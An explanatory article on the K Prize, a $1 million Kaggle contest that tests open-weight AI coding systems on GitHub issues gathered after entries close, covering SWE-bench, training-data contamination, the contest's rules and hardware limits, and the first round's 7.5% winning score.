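# The K Prize: a $1 million coding contest for open AI models, tested on GitHub issues collected after entries close

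## What the K Prize is and why it was created

The K Prize (short for Konwinski Prize) is a programming contest for AI systems, run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search engine Perplexity, announced it in December 2024. He promised $1 million to the first open-source AI that solves more than 90% of a set of GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests for software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The organisers collect these issues only after entries close, so no entrant can have trained on them. The best system in the first round solved 9 of the 120 issues.

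The test adapts an older one, SWE-bench, and Konwinski argued for a new contest largely by giving reasons to distrust SWE-bench scores.

### How SWE-bench works

Each project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository. When someone files an issue, a programmer can write a fix and submit it to the project's maintainers as a "pull request". If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the code. Careful programmers also add tests, short programs that check whether the software now does what it should. A merged fix with tests therefore leaves behind a plain-English description of the problem, the code before the fix, a solution the maintainers accepted, and an automatic way to check any other solution.

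Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used that record to build a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the fix, and kept a problem only if the software installed and ran without errors and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 problems.

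An AI system taking the exam gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines. The system must answer with a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average. A script applies the patch and runs the tests. Tests that failed before must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. If a single required test fails, the problem counts as unsolved. The share of problems a system solves is its resolve rate.

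One SWE-bench problem comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. A user reported that Sphinx misformatted sections headed "Other Parameters" whenever a certain setting was on, and pointed to the code that seemed to be at fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for this kind of work, along with the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The patch therefore failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the correct text. It may well have fixed the problem the user reported, but it counted as a failure because SWE-bench gives no partial credit.

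The best performer in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the problems when a keyword search chose which files it saw. Its score rose to 4.8% when it was given the right files, and to 5.9% when nearly everything in those files was hidden except the lines around the eventual fix. Finding the relevant code in a large codebase was clearly part of the difficulty, but Claude 2 still failed on most problems when shown roughly where the fix belonged.

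In a May 2024 blog post, *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, Konwinski praised SWE-bench as a good example of a benchmark because it tested something that AI systems could not yet do at a human level. The top score was then 12.5%, and the runner-up had 3.8%. By the time the K Prize launched that December, the top score was 55%, Albergotti (2024) reported in the Semafor article *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*. The rise came partly from better scaffolds, the programs around a model that let it search files, run code and check its own patches. It was also partly due to a different test, since the 55% was a score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset that did not exist in May.

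OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many of the original problems were unfair. Some issues were too vague to show which of several behaviours the tests checked for, and some tests rejected correct fixes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part in the review, and three of them checked each problem. They reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500.

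Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the 500 problems still had errors. A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), points to a larger share. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the 362 they did not examine may also have faults. In one case, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. An AI system cannot see the tests, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. If those 82 problems are as close to impossible as OpenAI judged them, a system with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The K Prize uses different issues but the same scoring method, and its threshold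 is 90%.

### The worry about contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

In *Why I built the Konwinski Prize*, posted the day after the launch, Konwinski gave two reasons for suspecting that SWE-bench had this problem. Its test set is public, so anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard can train on it. Even if the test set were private, its issues and code would still come from public repositories, on which most models train heavily. He wrote that he had long wondered "how the leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public".

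Keeping the test set secret would stop entrants from studying it, but it would not help if a model had already trained on the Sphinx repository, including the fix, along with the rest of GitHub. Collecting the issues after the deadline prevents both problems. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, partly suggested this in 2023 when they pointed out that their pipeline could keep producing new problems and that researchers could test a model on issues more recent than its training data.

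In 2024 there was little direct evidence for the suspicion that models had already seen the test problems. Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on problems fixed before 2023 with their results on later ones, which the models were less likely to have seen. Most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older problems and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4 dropped from 1.96% to zero, though the researchers could afford to run it on only a quarter of the problems. They found the results largely reassuring. But the scores were so low that contamination could not have inflated them much, and the comparison has little bearing on the far stronger systems that led the leaderboard by the end of 2024.

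Better evidence came after the contest had begun, in OpenAI's 2026 audit. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to prompt three other models, over as many as 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized about the SWE-bench Verified problems. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for at least some problems. One problem concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose username check accepted names ending in a line break. The fix replaces `$` in the check's pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. Gemini produced the issue, the file and the corrected pattern when given only the problem's ID.

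This supports Konwinski's second reason in particular, since a model can learn a fix from public repositories without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI's audit did not measure how many points contamination added to scores. It found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned an option that the issue never asks for but Django's release notes describe. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Still, all three models it questioned were released well after December 2024, so the audit is at best indirect evidence about the leaderboard that made Konwinski suspicious.

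### The launch, the aims and the people

Konwinski announced the prize on the evening of 11 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a major annual AI research conference, by posting the offer on Twitter from the stage. D. Sculley, the head of Kaggle, stood beside him with John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, the two lead creators of SWE-bench.

Konwinski listed three aims: to measure how well AI coders do when they cannot cheat, to offer a template for better benchmarks, and to move AI forward in the open. He repeated them almost word for word three months later. The first and third aims conflict somewhat. The contest admits only open-source code and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so it does not measure the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

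Konwinski seems to have accepted that cost willingly. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had worked on Apache Spark, an open-source engine for processing large amounts of data that later led to Databricks, and he wrote that he hoped entrants would feel the same sense of being swept up in something bigger than themselves. He also gave Albergotti a more practical motive. Large companies were putting data and computing power into ever larger models, and he thought prize money for independent developers would encourage "small AI", where progress has to come from better ideas. He placed little weight on winning itself: "It's just to catalyze energy and breakthroughs."

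The K Prize took its format from the Netflix Prize, which also offered $1 million and used real data. That contest, held from 2006 to 2009, sought a 10% improvement in the film company's predictions of how customers would rate films. Konwinski was impressed by a side effect he had watched firsthand, when the contest inspired his friend Matei Zaharia, later a co-founder of Databricks, to create Spark. His recollection of one case is weak evidence that a prize will speed up a field, but it explains why he chose a public competition instead of simply publishing another benchmark.

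He had the idea in early 2024 and put together a team of five: Chris Rytting, Justin Fiedler, Alex Shaw, K. Tighe and Lindsey Gregory. They adapted SWE-bench's collection pipeline and built the scoring on Kaggle's infrastructure. Kaggle hosted the contest and supplied computing power for entrants who could not afford their own. Yang and Jimenez's role is a little less clear. Albergotti described the test as a joint creation of Konwinski and SWE-bench, while Konwinski thanked the pair for "advice and help" with the pipeline.

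### How the Laude Institute came into it

The K Prize began as a private venture, and Konwinski told Albergotti that the prize money was his own. In March 2025, when the first round closed to entries with 616 teams, Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025), "I still intend to give a million bucks".

The Laude Institute opened on 23 June 2025. Konwinski (2025), in *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, introduced it as a nonprofit that helps computer scientists turn research into things people use. It operates through a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose written into its charter, and Konwinski committed $100 million to start the institute. Laude Ventures, an investment fund he had announced the day before the K Prize, is a separate body. His four co-founders at the institute were Rytting, Tighe, Fiedler and Gregory, and Shaw was on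 the founding technical staff, so the whole K Prize team was now the core of the institute.

Neither Konwinski's blog nor the institute's founding post records a handover of the contest, and the founding post does not mention the K Prize at all. Only Laude Institute's *Terms of service* (2025) might date the change. It lists KPrize.ai among the websites of Laude Research Institute PBC, the company side of the organisation, and gives its effective date as 1 January 2025. If the listing dates from then, the company was operating the contest's website within three weeks of the launch. But the line about KPrize.ai could be a later addition, since the same text covers the institute's grant applications and an index of researchers' impact, and Laude reserves the right to amend it without notice.

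The contest probably moved to the Laude Institute with its staff sometime in the first half of 2025, as an informal team became a named organisation. The institute now lists the K Prize on its homepage as one of the early projects it "helped ship", and credits Rytting, Fiedler, Shaw and Konwinski along with Yang and Jimenez. The move may have made little difference to the prize money, since the institute's first $100 million also came from Konwinski.

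## How the test is built after entries close

The K Prize organisers collect the GitHub issues for their test only after entrants have submitted their systems. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) give the K Prize as an example of what they call post-deadline data collection. How fair and informative the test is depends on how the organisers choose the issues and how Kaggle runs the entries.

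### Round one, step by step

After the launch in December 2024, entrants had three months to build a system from an open-weight model and a scaffold. They could practise on sample problems and submit to Kaggle, which ranked the entries on a public leaderboard. That ranking was provisional because it used existing issues, which the models could have trained on. Konwinski wrote that the organisers still had to collect a test set to find out the "real scores".

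Entries closed on 12 March 2025, after which nobody could submit a system or improve one already entered. Konwinski planned to announce the first winners on 11 June, which left 13 weeks to collect the issues and run the entries.

The pipeline that Konwinski's team adapted from SWE-bench keeps an issue only if maintainers have merged a fix with suitable tests. If the organisers accepted only issues first reported after 12 March, each bug had to be reported and its fix merged within those 13 weeks. That would bias the test towards bugs that maintainers can fix quickly. Konwinski doesn't say in his posts about the contest whether the organisers applied that cutoff. He also doesn't list the projects, describe any filters beyond SWE-bench's, or mention human reviewers.

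*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a similar project, started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in Python projects. About 153,400 remained after filters that required, among other things, a merged fix that included tests and changed no more than 15 files. The researchers then had to install each project and run SWE-bench's before-and-after check on its tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions, which worked for at least one problem in only 31% of the projects. The final set had 21,336 problems, about 5% of the original pull requests. The K Prize's 120 issues are probably a similarly selective sample, made up of bugs that come with good tests in projects that are easy to install.

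In the last step, Kaggle runs the frozen systems on its own machines without an internet connection. By then the fix for every test issue is public on GitHub, so a system with web access could download it. Each system's copy of the project must also leave out any later changes, or the system might find the fix in the project's history.

Such mistakes do happen in Kaggle contests. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest in which entrants had to spot artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one category at a time and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could use the time each file was saved to tell whether it contained a signal.

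### What freezing the entries does and doesn't prevent

Showing that a model has not memorized an ordinary benchmark requires knowing what was in its training data, which companies rarely publish. For the K Prize, it is enough to know when the entry was frozen and when the fix first appeared. If the fix appeared later, the model cannot have trained on it. Stealing the test set would not help entrants, because they can no longer change their systems by the time it exists.

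The organisers would have to date each fix by when its code was first posted, rather than when it was merged. A pull request can stay open for months before maintainers merge it, and its code is public all that time, so a fix merged in April could have been online since January.

*BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, gives some idea of how much this protection matters. It recalculated the scores of the top ten systems on two leaderboards after removing problems that appeared to be contaminated. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a system from 70% to about 62%. On problems rated at one to four hours of work, all ten systems lost more than a fifth of their score. The largest drop on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers languages such as Java and Rust, was 55.9%. These figures depend on how well the study's method detects contamination,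 a step that freezing the entries makes unnecessary.

A new issue can still come from an old project. If a model has trained on years of a project's code, it may have learned how the code is organised and how the maintainers prefer to fix things. This familiarity is not cheating, since human maintainers have it too. But Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, criticise SWE-bench Verified for concentrating on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, and the K Prize may well share this weakness because it uses an adapted version of the same pipeline.

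A good score on well-known projects may still overstate how well a system would handle a company's private code. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) addresses this by having experts write new tasks for codebases that the models are unlikely to know. The experts also base the grading on the task's specification, which should make the tests less likely to reject correct answers. But they have to write every task, whereas new GitHub issues appear without that work.

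Collecting issues after entries close doesn't make them clearer or their tests fairer. A bug report from April 2025 can still be vague, and its tests can require a function name that the report never mentions. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI paid people to review the issues and tests, but they missed many faults. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to automate the review by training a language model on the human reviewers' judgements. The model was 67% accurate on whether tests were fair and 79% accurate on whether issues were clear. About 80% of the issues used to check its clarity judgements had the same label, so always giving that label would have done as well. With only 120 issues, the K Prize team could have people check each one.

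In an online discussion of the launch, a commenter suggested a way to cheat despite the freeze. An entrant could find real bugs in many projects, keep quiet about them and train a system on the fixes. After the deadline, the entrant would report the bugs, submit the fixes and hope that the organisers picked them for the test. The commenter thought this was a long shot and probably not worth the effort, since the organisers might pick none of those bugs.

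That answer is convincing for the $1 million but less so for first place. To score above 90% on a test of 120 issues, a system must solve at least 109, so a cheat who could honestly solve nine would need 100 planted bugs in the test. But the top entry earns at least $50,000 whatever its score, as Albergotti reported, and the best system in round one solved only nine issues, so a few planted bugs could have changed the winner. Maintainers would still have to accept every planted fix, and the reports and fixes would stay on GitHub for the organisers to inspect.

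### The alternatives, and whom each one relies on

Other benchmark designers have tried to keep test problems out of training data by keeping them secret or replacing them often. Each approach requires people to trust a different party.

For secret tests such as FrontierMath and Scale AI's SEAL Leaderboards, experts write the questions and the organisers keep them private. But testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the servers of the company that made it. Many companies offer settings that stop them from storing the questions, though users have to trust the company to keep its word and every researcher to choose the right settings. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network.

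Outsiders also can't rerun a secret test to check the results. FACTS Grounding, another benchmark, publishes half of its questions as a compromise. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it, though this comparison would not reveal a leak of both halves.

The SWE-rebench team, at the cloud-computing company Nebius, keeps collecting new GitHub issues instead. It marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues predate the model's release. It also runs every model itself, five times, with the same simple scaffold and instructions. That makes it easier to compare models, while the K Prize compares whole systems, including any scaffold an entrant has built.

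SWE-rebench offers the same guarantee as the K Prize if a model's weights were released before an issue was written. But people mostly want to know about the newest models, which have the fewest issues written after their release. In SWE-rebench's first comparison, which used issues from March and April 2025, seven of the 11 models had come out after 1 March, so some of the issues could have been written before those models were released. Contamination was still unlikely, because a model's training data usually ends months before its release, but readers have to trust the developer's account of when training ended.

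*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark from Microsoft with planned monthly updates. The first version had 1,319 problems from 93 Python projects. The main advance was automating the installation work. An AI agent reads a project's setup files and tries commands until the software runs, and a second agent checks the result by running the project's tests. Because old code often breaks with newer versions of the packages it relies on, the first agent can install only versions that existed when the code was written. The researchers then run the tests several times and drop any problem with inconsistent results.

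The issues in that first version date from January 2024 to April 2025. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested included GPT-4.1, which came out on 14 April 2025, so nearly all of the issues were older than that model. Frequent updates lower the risk of contamination, but they remove it only if the comparison is limited to issues newer than the model.

Because the issues are collected after the deadline, people have to trust the host, Kaggle, to keep the entries frozen and offline, and the organisers to choose the issues fairly. A small change to the filters could make the test easier or harder, or favour one kind of system, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Publishing exact selection rules before the deadline would remove most of that worry. It would also protect Konwinski, who promised to pay the prize with his own money and so could face suspicion if the test seemed unreasonably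 hard.

Sculley and colleagues consider competitions the best of these options. They argue that a test can't be both repeatable by anyone and certain to be new to models, because others need the published problems to repeat it, and models may have seen anything published. Instead of keeping a fixed test, they would repeat the procedure with new problems each time and run hundreds or thousands of entries on them at once. The problems would then be equally new to every system, whereas on an ordinary benchmark, the makers of later models have had more chance to train on the test.

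All 11 authors worked at Kaggle, which belongs to Google, and they conclude that AI researchers should treat competitions like Kaggle's as the "gold standard". They disclose the connection, and their reasoning about dates holds regardless of where they worked. Their case against frequently updated benchmarks is weaker. They object that recent data from the public internet could still leak into training, but the K Prize's issues come from the public internet too. The freeze and the offline run protect the K Prize, and neither requires a competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model, wait three months and test it offline on newer issues. A competition adds many entrants with a reason to build good scaffolds.

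### What the waiting costs

Newer models can overtake the entries during the three months organisers spend collecting issues. Alibaba's Qwen3 models came out in April 2025, too late for round one but well before the winners were due to be announced. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version, it solved about four times as many recent issues as an older Qwen coding model of the same size, which often failed to follow the scaffold's required format. A K Prize result published in June therefore reflects what entrants could build in March. Entrants also don't learn how their systems did on the new issues until the round ends, so they can't use the results to improve their entries during the round.

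Each test set works for only one round, because its issues and fixes stay on GitHub and developers can train new models on them. The organisers could reuse the set to study old entries, but they would have to wait and collect new issues for another round.

That makes it hard to tell whether systems are improving from one round to the next, because a higher score could just mean easier issues. Badertdinov and colleagues found that the same models scored differently on issues from different months. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% on January's issues to 26.7% on those from March and April, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 8.5% to 12.2%. Shifts of about four points matter in a contest whose first winner scored 7.5%. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, the organisers couldn't correct for these shifts by adjusting every score by the same amount. They could rerun the best frozen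 entries from one round on the next round's issues to see how much of any change came from the test itself.

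## The prize money, open weights and limited compute

### How much an entry could win

The $1 million prize for the first system to score above 90% remained available after round one. When entries closed, Konwinski wrote that his team was already working on the next phase. Albergotti reported that the top entry would receive at least $50,000, and the first winner received exactly that amount.

People discussing the launch online put the total pool at between $100,000 and $1,225,000, depending on the top scores. If those figures are right, at least $50,000 was left for other entrants when the winner got only the $50,000 minimum, and $225,000 was available on top of the $1 million prize. The prizes rose with the score, so a system that reached 50% would presumably have earned more than $50,000. Konwinski doesn't say in his posts how much more, or how the lower places shared the rest.

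The smaller prizes must have been the realistic goal for most entrants. When the contest opened, no system, open or closed, was close to 90% even on SWE-bench Verified, and the K Prize admitted only open models.

### What a wrong patch cost

On SWE-bench, a failed patch scores zero, the same as no patch, so a system loses nothing by guessing. The K Prize seems to have deducted points for wrong answers. clist.by, which collects contest results, lists a provisional score of −1 for the K Prize entrant in 526th place, and a plain resolve rate can't go below zero. The −1 might only be a code for an entry that crashed, but that would not easily explain the −0.03 listed for the entrant in 189th place.

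The simplest rule that fits both numbers gives one point for a solved issue, takes one away for a wrong patch and gives nothing for a skipped issue:

score = (issues solved − wrong patches) ÷ all issues

An entry that got everything wrong would then score −1. If entrants had to answer every issue, a score of −0.03 would mean solving 48.5% of them, which is not believable for 189th place in a contest whose winner solved 7.5%. So either entrants could skip issues or the penalty for a wrong patch was much less than a point. Konwinski's posts don't give the official formula or make clear whether the 90% referred to this score or to the plain resolve rate.

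The difference would have been small for the $1 million prize. With 120 issues, a plain resolve rate above 90% requires 109 correct patches. Under the rule above, 109 would still be enough if the system skipped the other 11 issues. If it answered every issue, it would need 115 correct patches, because 114 right and six wrong gives a score of exactly 90%.

The penalty for wrong patches makes a large difference to low-scoring systems. A system that solved nine issues and got the other 111 wrong would score −0.85, while one that skipped every issue would score zero. Under this rule, a patch with probability *p* of being right is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, so submitting it raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A system that can fix one bug in ten therefore has to work out which one. It could write a test that reproduces the bug, run the project's existing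 tests, or generate several patches and see whether they agree. The 13th-place entry scored 0.00, according to clist.by, about what it would have earned by skipping every issue.

Such a penalty makes practical sense because maintainers have to read every patch they receive, and a tool that sends them ten bad ones for each good one wastes their time. But it makes K Prize results harder to compare with SWE-bench scores, because systems on SWE-bench are free to guess. Konwinski's announcement of the winner, quoted in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*, gives the raw count of 9 issues out of 120. If the winning system held back patches it was unsure of, it might have solved a few more by guessing.

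### What had to be open

Konwinski required open-weight models and open-source code, including the scaffold, so other people could read, run and change the whole system. He promised the money to an "open source AI", but didn't require entrants to release the model's training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

Entrants didn't have to train a model from scratch. They could start with one that a company had already released, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and work on the scaffold or train the model further on programming problems. This made the contest affordable for individuals, but it also made them dependent on companies like Meta and Alibaba, which had paid for the expensive initial training and released the models for free.

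Konwinski attributed the rule to his enthusiasm for open source, where people build on each other's work. With the code and weights public, entrants in the next round could start from the winning system.

Entrants could not have used most closed models anyway, because Kaggle ran the entries offline and programs can reach those models only over the internet.

A connection to a closed model would also have undermined the freeze. Kaggle can store a copy of an open-weight model in March and know that the same model is running in June, but a company can retrain or replace a model on its own servers in the meantime. Even an honest company might update its model with code from GitHub that included the fixes. Konwinski also wanted the results to be public property. Without that aim, a company could in principle have given Kaggle its private weights to run offline under a confidentiality agreement.

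### What fits on four L4s

A commenter in the launch discussion said entries were limited to four Nvidia L4 GPUs and roughly four to six minutes per issue. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models, and the L4 is a small, low-power one. Konwinski doesn't mention either limit in his posts, so the calculations below depend on the commenter having read the rules correctly.

Each L4 has 24 GB of memory, so the four have 96 GB in total. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, must all fit in that memory for the model to run at a useful speed. Developers usually release them at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Entrants could shrink a model by rounding its parameters to 8 or 4 bits, though this usually reduces its quality somewhat.

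| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 203 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | about 336 GB |

A 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the Qwen models that many developers used for coding, fits in 96 GB without any rounding. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fits at 8 bits. The openness rule also allowed the strongest open-weight models, but they were too large to use in practice. The largest Llama model of the time had 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 while the round was open, has 671 billion. Neither comes close to fitting, even at 4 bits. To fit DeepSeek-R1, an entrant would have had to store each parameter in little more than one bit.

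The parameters can't take up all the memory, because the model also needs room for the text it is working on. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits leaves 32 GB for that. This is enough for many source files but far too little for a codebase of 438,000 lines, the SWE-bench average, so the scaffold has to find the relevant files first.

Time was probably just as tight. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard model has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. An L4 can read about 300 GB per second, so four of them can read 1,200 GB per second at best. At 64 GB per token, that allows about 19 tokens per second, or 5,600 in five minutes. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each would raise the five-minute maximum to about 22,500 tokens.

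A typical fix is short, so 5,600 tokens is plenty for the patch, but the same allowance has to cover everything else the model writes, including its reasoning, searches and any tests. Running the project's tests also uses up time. A system can partly get around these limits by writing several patches at once, since one pass through the parameters can serve all of them. This helps with comparing candidates, but not when the contents of one file determine which file to open next.

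At four to six minutes per issue, one entry would need 8 to 12 hours for 120 issues. Running one entry from each of the 616 teams would take roughly 4,900 to 7,400 hours on a four-GPU machine. Kaggle supplied the computing power, so it had an obvious reason to limit its use. The limit applied only to the test run, so a team with its own cluster could still have spent far more than its rivals on training a small model beforehand.

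### The case for small AI

Konwinski presented small scale as part of the contest's purpose. He told Albergotti that he wanted people absorbed enough in the problem to work late into the night, and that he expected work on smaller models to reinvigorate research. A student can test an idea on a 32-billion-parameter model with rented hardware, but hardly anyone outside a large company can train a model with several hundred billion parameters.

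Albergotti adds that some researchers see the human brain, which runs on bread and water, as evidence that AI models could be much smaller. The brain does use little energy, about 20 watts, while four L4s can draw nearly 300. But it has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells, far more than any model in the table has parameters, so it is poor evidence that models could be smaller. If anything, it suggests that a very large network can run on little power, which doesn't help someone limited to 96 GB of memory.

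The commenter who gave the hardware limits argued that they made a 90% score "pretty much impossible", since no model that could run on those machines in that time would be so much better than the best models in the world. This was a strong argument in early 2025. A good scaffold can improve a small model's score, but the leading closed systems had good scaffolds too, along with larger models and more time. If the commenter was right, Konwinski ran almost no risk of having to pay the $1 million in round one.

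### Whether $1 million was enough

Other people objected that the prize was far too small. Albergotti quotes one of them, from the programmers' forum Hacker News: "If your AI can do this, it's worth several orders of magnitude more." Read literally, that means at least $100 million. Another commenter offered $2 million for the winning system and full rights to it, but put up no money.

Konwinski agreed that such a system would be worth much more, but said that people who work on open-source AI tend to care about having an impact and being part of something bigger, and would share their work without a prize. He thought of the money as a thank-you gift to them, and perhaps a way to draw in a few people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

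The $1 million prize is generous, but it is weaker as an incentive because a winner might earn more by keeping the system private. Konwinski didn't ask for any rights to the winning work, but the winner had to publish the code and weights, so competitors could then run the same system. A team that privately reached 90% would have had good reason to start a company instead of entering.

Konwinski's own career shows that people can publish their code and still make money from it. Databricks grew out of Spark, which anyone could use for free, and investors had just valued the company at $62 billion when the K Prize launched. Databricks sells a service built around the software, and a K Prize winner could have tried the same. The winner would also have had the $1 million and a lot of free publicity.

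The objection also depends on the winner being far ahead of everyone else. One commenter pointed out that the leading teams on Kaggle tend to finish close together, and a buyer won't pay billions for something that the runner-up can nearly match. Experience at Kaggle gives this some support. Sculley and colleagues report that combining a contest's entries hardly ever improves much on the best one, which suggests that the leaders have already found most of what the data and limits allow. A high score would also have shown only that a system could fix the kind of issue in the test, with a merged fix and suitable tests. A company would pay less for that than for a system that could handle 90% of its programmers' work.

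Some commenters compared the prize to free software such as the Linux operating system, the database SQLite and the file-transfer tool curl, whose developers gave away work worth more than anyone could have paid for it. Others replied that hobbyists could write those programs on ordinary computers, whereas AI takes investment that investors expect to earn back. Training a large model does take that kind of investment, but K Prize entrants could download one and only had to make it work on four small GPUs.

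Sculley and colleagues agree with Konwinski about what motivates people. They write that Kaggle competitors often care more about recognition for sharing useful ideas than about winning prizes, and note that the median featured contest in the previous year drew 1,400 forum messages. The messages show that competitors talk to each other a great deal even with money at stake, but not how many would have competed without it.

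## The first round: 9 of 120 issues solved, and why so few

Konwinski announced the result on 24 July 2025, six weeks later than planned. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, an engineer from Brazil who worked alone, came first among the 616 teams by solving 9 of the 120 issues, or 7.5%, and won $50,000. In the announcement, which ITC.ua reprinted, Konwinski doesn't name the model behind the winning entry, describe its scaffold, give the scores of the runners-up or say how many patches the winner submitted. Since the contest seems to have deducted points for wrong patches, it matters whether the nine correct ones came from 120 attempts or from 15.

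### How precise the 7.5% is

With only 120 issues, a slightly different selection could have changed the score noticeably. Wilson's method, which suits small percentages, gives a range for the system's underlying success rate. For a solved share *p* of *n* issues, the 95% range is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for 9 solved out of 120 is 4.0% to 13.6%. The calculation treats the issues as a random sample of the kind the organisers collect, so the range doesn't apply to other kinds of programming.

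The true rate is more likely in the lower part of that range, because the winner of a large contest has usually had some luck. A system that solves 5% of such issues in the long run has about a 15% chance of solving nine or more out of 120. If ten teams entered systems that good, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve nine or more is about 80%.

Luck can't explain the distance from other scores, though. A system that solved 34% of the issues would have fixed about 41 of them.

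### What people made of the score

ITC.ua compared the K Prize score of 7.5% with the top SWE-bench scores of the time, which were 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full set. The full set is the closer match, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague issues and unfair tests from Verified, and Konwinski hasn't described a similar review for the K Prize.

Konwinski took the result as a warning about hype. *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%* (Latif, 2025) quotes him as saying that failing to get past 10% on a contamination-free SWE-bench was "the reality check for me". According to ITC.ua, he also conceded that the results would have been different if the big labs had entered their largest models, but he was happy with that because running offline with limited computing power favours smaller, open models.

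The concession undercuts the warning, because if larger models would have done much better, the score is a reality check on small open systems from early 2025, not on AI coding in general. Some coverage missed this distinction. For example, the summary at the top of Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* attributes the 7.5% to "top AI models", none of which took part.

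Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who studies how people evaluate AI, was more careful. Latif reports that he called the contest important for fair evaluation and said existing leaderboards may not reflect how well models perform. This concern is a reason to test systems on new issues, regardless of the winning score.

### Scaffolds tuned to SWE-bench

Developers have had the same SWE-bench problems since 2023, so they can tune a scaffold to those specific problems. They can also run a system several times and publish the best result, which SWE-rebench's maintainers criticise for overstating what a system can do.

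Elaborate scaffolds probably added only a few points to the leading scores. *SWE-bench Verified* (Vals AI, 2026) covers tests of 88 combinations of model and scaffold, nearly all with a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two weeks after the K Prize result, scored 69.0% with the minimal scaffold. A model of that period could therefore get close to the 75% record without an elaborate scaffold.

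More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored 82.6% with the minimal scaffold, 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with a scaffold from the company Factory. Scaffolds can matter more for weak models, which may fail simply because they don't follow the required format. That could have hurt some K Prize entries, but entrants had three months to fix such problems.

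### Contamination

Contamination can inflate SWE-bench scores, but it doesn't explain why a system fails on new issues. The direct way to measure how much contamination contributes to the gap between SWE-bench and K Prize scores would be to run the winning system on both, but Konwinski gave no SWE-bench score for it in his announcement.

The provisional leaderboard used old issues, which the models might have seen in training, yet the 13th-place entry scored 0.00. This suggests that few teams had a system that could reliably fix even those bugs, which may help explain why so few issues were solved in the first round.

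SWE-rebench's issues from March and April 2025 are better evidence, since the K Prize organisers were collecting theirs at the same time. GPT-4.1 solved 26.7% of the SWE-rebench issues, and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick solved 12.2%, which is within the 4.0–13.6% range for the K Prize winner. The winner's score of 7.5% was therefore not far from what a well-known open model could do on new issues that spring.

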